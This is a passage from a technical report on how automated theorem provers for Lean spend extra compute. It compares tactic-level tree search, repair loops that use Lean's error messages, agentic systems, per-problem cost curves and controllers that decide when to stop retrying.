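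The choice of problems also affects the slopes. Yu and colleagues chose about equal numbers of problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL could and could not solve with a small sampling budget, so that model starts near 50% and the problems left are mostly ones it finds hard. STP builds on the same family of models, so it probably fails on many of the same problems. STP and BFS-Prover also differ in training and in the units of their largest budgets, which are 3,200 complete proofs for STP and up to 102,400 single tactics for BFS-Prover.

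Yu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 17.41% of the problems with 32 passes of best-first search, but 47.98% with only 32 whole proofs. The model had learned to write whole proofs, so much of the gap probably comes from asking it for single tactics. Search did help the same model when it used RMaxTS, which lets it keep writing long stretches of proof.

### How search wastes its budget

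A search tree can fill up with near-identical states. Two tactics may do the same thing, or a rewrite and its reverse may lead back to the start. When several tactics create the same subgoals, HTPS keeps only one of them, and it also removes tactics that would create a loop. RMaxTS merges identical states. But a state that differs only by an unneeded hypothesis still counts as new, and RMaxTS rewards the search for reaching it.

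Checking proofs adds to the computation required. The largest RMaxTS run on miniF2F, with 32 × 6400 samples per problem, needed 48 A100 GPUs and about 2,000 CPUs for up to 48 hours, or about 40 CPUs per GPU and up to nine GPU-hours per problem. Loading Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, takes up much of the time spent checking a single proof, so Yu and colleagues load it once and share it across many parallel checks. BFS-Prover puts a time limit on each tactic, which prevents slow tactics from holding up the search but can reject some that would have worked.

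A poor scoring function can be worse than none. In an environment that Lample and colleagues built for proving identities, HTPS solved 78.1% of the problems with its normal critic, 65.6% with the critic removed and every open goal scored 0.5, and 63.1% with a critic trained to give 0 to every goal the search had not solved. Many of those unsolved goals may have been provable if the search had continued. On theorems from Metamath, another proof system, the critic trained this way matched the normal one on the test set, so the effect depends on the setting. The systems also learned from their own searches during these experiments, so the scores reflect training as well as search.

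Some headline scores combine several searches. BFS-Prover's 72.95% on miniF2F counts every problem solved with α at 0, 0.5 or 1. This is about two points more than the 70.83% with α = 0.5 alone, but *BFS-Prover* lists the budget only as "accumulative". If each setting had 2,048 passes, the combined score used three times as many. At 1.2 points per doubling, that would add about 1.9 points even with α unchanged, so most of the gain may come from the extra passes. "Cumulative" can also refer to training. Lample and colleagues' cumulative 58.6% on miniF2F's validation problems counts every problem their model solved at least once while training on those same problems. The model scored 41.0% on the unseen test problems.

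### AlphaProof: more search or more training

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's tactic-level search system. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. HTPS multiplies the values of subgoals, whereas AlphaProof uses the value of the subgoal with the longest remaining proof, so five moderately hard subgoals count no worse than one.

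They measured compute in time on TPUs, Google's AI processors, averaged over the problems in each benchmark. They raised the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, 360 times as much. This added over 10 points, or a little over one point per doubling, on both past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and a held-out part of PutnamBench.

For problems that search leaves unsolved, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, tries to prove them, and trains its network on the results, which makes the network better at the original problem. This training added another 15 points on both benchmarks over the 12-hour search, and solved many new problems within the first 50 TPU-days. But 50 TPU-days is 100 times the compute of the 12-hour search, and the full runs lasted hundreds of TPU-days.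 If search kept gaining at its earlier rate, 400 TPU-days would add about 11 points, so training on variants may be better than more search at this scale, but by much less than 15 points.

Training can also reduce the search needed at test time. After about 80,000 TPU-days of main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach this level even with far more search.

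### Tactic-level search in 2026

Two of the strongest systems of 2026, h1 and Goedel-Architect, spend their extra compute on revising whole proofs or plans, so strong results that year did not depend on searching a tree of single tactics. We can't tell from their scores how much a tactic-level search would have added.

Lean's automation also includes tactic-level search. For example, the tactic `aesop` runs a best-first search over a set of tagged lemmas, so a model that writes `aesop` in a whole proof uses a small tree search for that step. This works only when the goal suits the tactic's fixed rules. Yu and colleagues examined 100 failed proofs from each of five whole-proof provers and found misused automation in 43% to 78% of them, depending on the prover.

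## Revising proofs with Lean's feedback, and choosing between longer and more attempts

When Lean rejects a proof, it returns error messages. Refinement uses these messages to revise the failed proof, whereas independent sampling starts a new proof without them. Each revision uses compute that could have gone to a new attempt, so refinement is worthwhile only if it solves more problems than extra samples would with the same compute.

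### One repair loop

Suppose the theorem is that 2n + 1 ≤ n² for every whole number n from 3 upwards, and the model first tries a single tactic:

```lean
theorem sq_bound (n : Nat) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 2 * n + 1 ≤ n * n := by
  omega
```

`omega` handles only linear arithmetic, so it treats `n * n` as an unknown unrelated to `n`. It fails, and the error message lists constraints that a possible counterexample might satisfy, with `n` and `n * n` as separate unknowns. The next prompt contains the theorem, the failed proof and this message. A model that spots the problem can supply the missing link:

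```lean
theorem sq_bound (n : Nat) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 2 * n + 1 ≤ n * n := by
  have h2 : 3 * n ≤ n * n := Nat.mul_le_mul_right n h
  omega
```

`omega` can now use a linear fact about `n * n`, and 3n is at least 2n + 3, so Lean accepts the proof and the loop stops. If the proof had failed again, the loop would have put it and Lean's messages into the next prompt, repeating this until a proof passed or the loop reached a cap on rounds, tokens or money.

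### What repair adds to Goedel-Prover-V2

Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to revise its own proofs as well as write new ones. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of repair raised the 32B model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. But repair also uses more outputs, up to 96 per problem for 32 attempts with two repairs each, so the table compares repair with plain sampling at similar numbers of outputs.

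| Attempts with repair | Outputs, at most | Score with repair | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96 | 90.4% | 89.8% at 64, 90.5% at 128 |
| 64 | 192 | 91.4% | 90.5% at 128, 91.0% at 256 |
| 256 | 768 | 92.3% | 91.6% at 512, 91.8% at 1024 |
| 1024 | 3,072 | 92.6% | 92.0% at 2048, 92.2% at 4096 |

In the first row, repair does no better than the same number of fresh samples would. In the other rows, it beats even the larger plain sample, but only by about one problem.

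Repair looks better if we assume that every attempt uses its maximum number of tokens. The limit is 30,000 tokens for a plain attempt and 40,000 for an attempt with both repairs. By that count, 32 repaired attempts use as many tokens as about 43 plain ones, which would score roughly 89%. But repair could lengthen a shorter attempt by a larger proportion than these limits suggest. If the first proof took 12,000 tokens, for example, two repairs could triple the length of the attempt and still keep it under 40,000. The actual token use of repair probably lies between the two counts.

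Longer repair gives clearer evidence. With up to five rounds of repair and a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt, the model averaged 92.7% with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 plain samples. That comparison somewhat overstates repair's advantage, because plain sampling had almost stopped improving long before 8,192 samples. It is fairer to compare them by their token limits, which make the 32 long attempts equal to about 137 plain samples. Plain sampling scored 90.5% with 128 samples, so repair was ahead by about two points, or five problems.

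When Lin and colleagues ran the revision loop without Lean's error messages, the score fell significantly, even though the model still had the extra rounds. The messages themselves must therefore have helped, although some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt, since the model had learned to revise with messages. Removing the model's earlier reasoning but keeping the messages lowered the score only slightly.

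In its light setting (8 to 16 attempts, each revised up to 8 to 16 times), ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved problem 2 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad with a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 samples. Without revision, the same problem took 8,192 samples. Revision therefore reduced the number of samples by a factor of 32 to 128 on this problem, but the average reduction may be much smaller. *Seed-Prover* describes two common kinds of revision, one that fixes syntax errors and one that reworks the proof sketch. The second kind may change the whole line of reasoning, which makes it more like a new attempt that takes earlier failures into account.

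The settings that use more compute put one loop inside another. In the medium setting, difficult lemmas get their own 8 × 8 refinement budget. The heavy setting starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each in the light setting. If every conjecture used its full 8 × 8 budget, the total would be about 320,000 outputs.

### Dividing a fixed budget between rounds and samples

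*OProver* directly tests the choice between longer and more attempts. Its experiments fix the total number of outputs at B = R × k, where k is the number of independent chains and R is the number of rounds in each. The prompt contains only the latest failed proof, Lean's messages about it, and some related proofs from a library, so it doesn't keep growing as the chain gets longer.

Chains of sixteen rounds, the longest tested, worked best on four of the five benchmarks at medium and large budgets. The exception was PutnamBench, where OProver-32B with a budget of B = 256 solved 11.3% of problems using 32 chains of eight rounds and 10.7% using 16 chains of sixteen.

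Let p be the chance that a chain solves a given problem in its first eight rounds, and q the chance that it does so in the next eight if the first eight fail. By the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, two eight-round chains solve the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)², while one sixteen-round chain solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The longer chain is therefore better when q is larger than p, meaning that a failed chain is more likely to succeed in eight more rounds than a new chain is in its first eight.

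A budget of 256 outputs allows 32 short chains of 8 outputs or 16 long chains of 16. If each short chain has a probability p = 1% of solving a problem, the 32 short chains solve it with probability 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5%. The result for long chains depends on q, the probability that the second half of a chain solves the problem after the first half has failed. The 16 long chains solve it with probability 38.4% if q is 2%, but only 21.4% if q is 0.5%.

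*OProver* attributes the PutnamBench result to each chain's low probability of success, p. When p is small, halving the number of chains nearly halves the overall chance of success, but longer chains can make up for the loss if they double p. Low odds alone therefore don't explain why eight rounds did better. The later rounds must also have been less productive than new starts, perhaps because many chains were stuck with a bad approach. The difference is only about four problems out of 672, with no error margin.

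*OProver* also reports that removing feedback lowers OProver-32B's score from 93.3% to 88.4% on miniF2F and from 11.3% to 7.0% on PutnamBench. This comparison does not match compute, because it sets 32 single outputs against 32 chains of several outputs each. In the budget experiments, which allow a fairer comparison, the model scored 87.5% on miniF2F and 6.4% on PutnamBench with only eight outputs in total, divided in the best way. That is almost as much as it scored with 32 single outputs. Feedback therefore saves compute, although choosing the best division after seeing the results slightly favours feedback.

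### When one attempt contains a whole search

General-purpose language models can now write enough Lean to run much longer revision loops. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built such a loop around Claude Opus 4.5 and tested each part on 100 PutnamBench problems. Sampling up to 50 independent proofs almost never solved the hardest problems. Adding Lean's feedback gave the largest improvement, but a model that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems than when it was shown its last five attempts, at 20% lower total cost.

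A single attempt can run to 50 iterations in AxProverBase and to 16 plan revisions in Goedel-Architect. Goedel-Architect's plan is a graph of lemmas leading to the theorem, and separate provers work on the lemmas in parallel. When a prover fails to prove a lemma, the system records whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, then revises the plan, keeping the lemmas already proved. For one Putnam problem, the plan assumed that every non-decreasing, completely multiplicative function on the whole numbers is a power function. A prover refuted this with the function that is always zero, and the next plan added the missing condition f(1) = 1.

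Chung and colleagues show how much pass@1 depends on the length of a single attempt. Goedel-Architect solved 200 PutnamBench problems (29.8%) with its first plans and 508 (75.6%) after 16 revisions. Either percentage could be its pass@1, depending on where the attempt stops.

### Cost per problem

Moalla and colleagues report a cost curve instead of the number of attempts. For each spending cap, they count the problems h1 solves within the cap and average the spending over all problems, solved or not. Suppose h1 solves one problem for $0.50 and another for $4, and fails on a third after $10. With a cap of $1, it solves one problem at an average cost of ($0.50 + $1 + $1)/3, or $0.83. With a cap of $5, it solves two at an average of $3.17.

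They count money because tokens differ widely in price. An output token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has already processed and stored in a cache. On 51 problems that h1 solved and AxProverBase did not, with both running Gemini 3 Flash, h1 used about 24 million tokens per problem and AxProverBase about 10 million. But most of h1's tokens were cached input, whereas AxProverBase kept writing complete new proofs, so at the listed prices h1 cost about $5 per problem and AxProverBase about $20.

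On PutnamBench, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 problems at $1.08 per problem, which is an estimate because the local servers did not record how much input came from the cache. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47, using up to four attempts. Moalla and colleagues present this as a comparison with the same model, but Goedel-Architect started from informal proofs, some of them written by the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Goedel-Architect's basic run is a closer comparison because it used only V4 Flash and no informal proofs. It solved 508 problems at $0.44 per problem, and h1 reached the same number at $0.46.

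The curve also shows the cost of additional solutions. When h1's average spending per problem rose from $0.46 to $0.69, it solved 46 more problems, at about $3.40 each. Raising the average to $1.08 solved another 44, at about $6 each. With the more expensive GPT-5.5, repeated attempts at the last two PutnamBench problems added about $5,800 to the cost.

Prices are only a proxy for compute because they include the provider's profit margin, can change even if the model doesn't, and leave out the processor time Lean uses. They are most useful for comparing two methods that run the same model at the same token prices.

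### One long attempt or several

An h1 attempt can change approach any number of times, so it can escape a bad idea without starting again. Moalla and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro by running h1 16 times on each of six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the five problems that h1 solved at least once, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time and cost $138 on average, including failures. Reaching at least that rate with groups of three attempts, stopped at the first accepted proof, cost $202.

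However, single attempts never succeeded more than 82.5% of the time. Repeated attempts did better at larger budgets, where groups of three succeeded about 96% of the time.

Running several attempts can cost less than running one when some attempts succeed quickly and others get stuck. Moalla and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an attempt succeeds for $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. At least one of two parallel attempts succeeds 99% of the time, and the pair costs $9.92 on average, because one usually succeeds quickly and the other is then stopped.

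On the sixth problem, Erdős 125, all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system with a more elaborate search, solved it in half of its attempts. Including this problem lowers h1's single-attempt success rate from 82.5% to 68.75%, slightly below AlphaProof Nexus's 71.67%.

Long attempts also failed on a theorem about permutation groups. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed to prove it eleven times, at a combined cost of $6,000. MerLean, a system that breaks theorems into lemmas, proved it in just over three hours with the same model. h1 later proved it with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

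Many of h1's other results come from single runs. One run is enough to show that a system can solve a problem, but not that it is slightly better than another system. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, four runs of h1 with the same model solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 theorems.

### Deciding when to stop

In Goedel-Architect's basic PutnamBench run, the 164 unsolved problems accounted for about 64% of the $294 spent. A lower cap would have saved some of this money but also cut off problems that needed only a little more work.

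Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, use the failed attempts themselves to decide when to stop. Their system breaks a theorem into lemmas and uses Goedel-Prover-V2-8B to attempt the proofs. After at least two failures on the same target, a controller calculates

τ = q − λc,

where q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its expected cost in output tokens, and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. If τ is positive, the prover tries again. Otherwise the system discards the current set of lemmas and makes a new one, up to a fixed limit.

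Suppose an attempt uses 10,000 tokens and λ is 0.004 per thousand tokens. Their product is 0.04, so the prover continues if q is 5% and stops if it is 3%. At this value of λ, the user is willing to use up to 250,000 tokens per expected success.

The controller estimates c from the average length of earlier attempts. It estimates q with logistic regression, using the number of failures, the similarity of the failed proofs and the variety of Lean's error messages. For example, if every attempt ends in the same error, the prover may be stuck.

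On 85 PutnamBench problems, the controller needed on average 28.9% less budget than a fixed number of attempts to reach the same accuracy. With the same budget, its accuracy was 7.9% higher. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues did not test the controller on repair loops, where each attempt builds on the last. Such loops may need a different rule, because the controller's rule accounts only for the next attempt. A revision that is unlikely to finish the proof may still establish a lemma that makes a later success likely, and the rule would not include that benefit.
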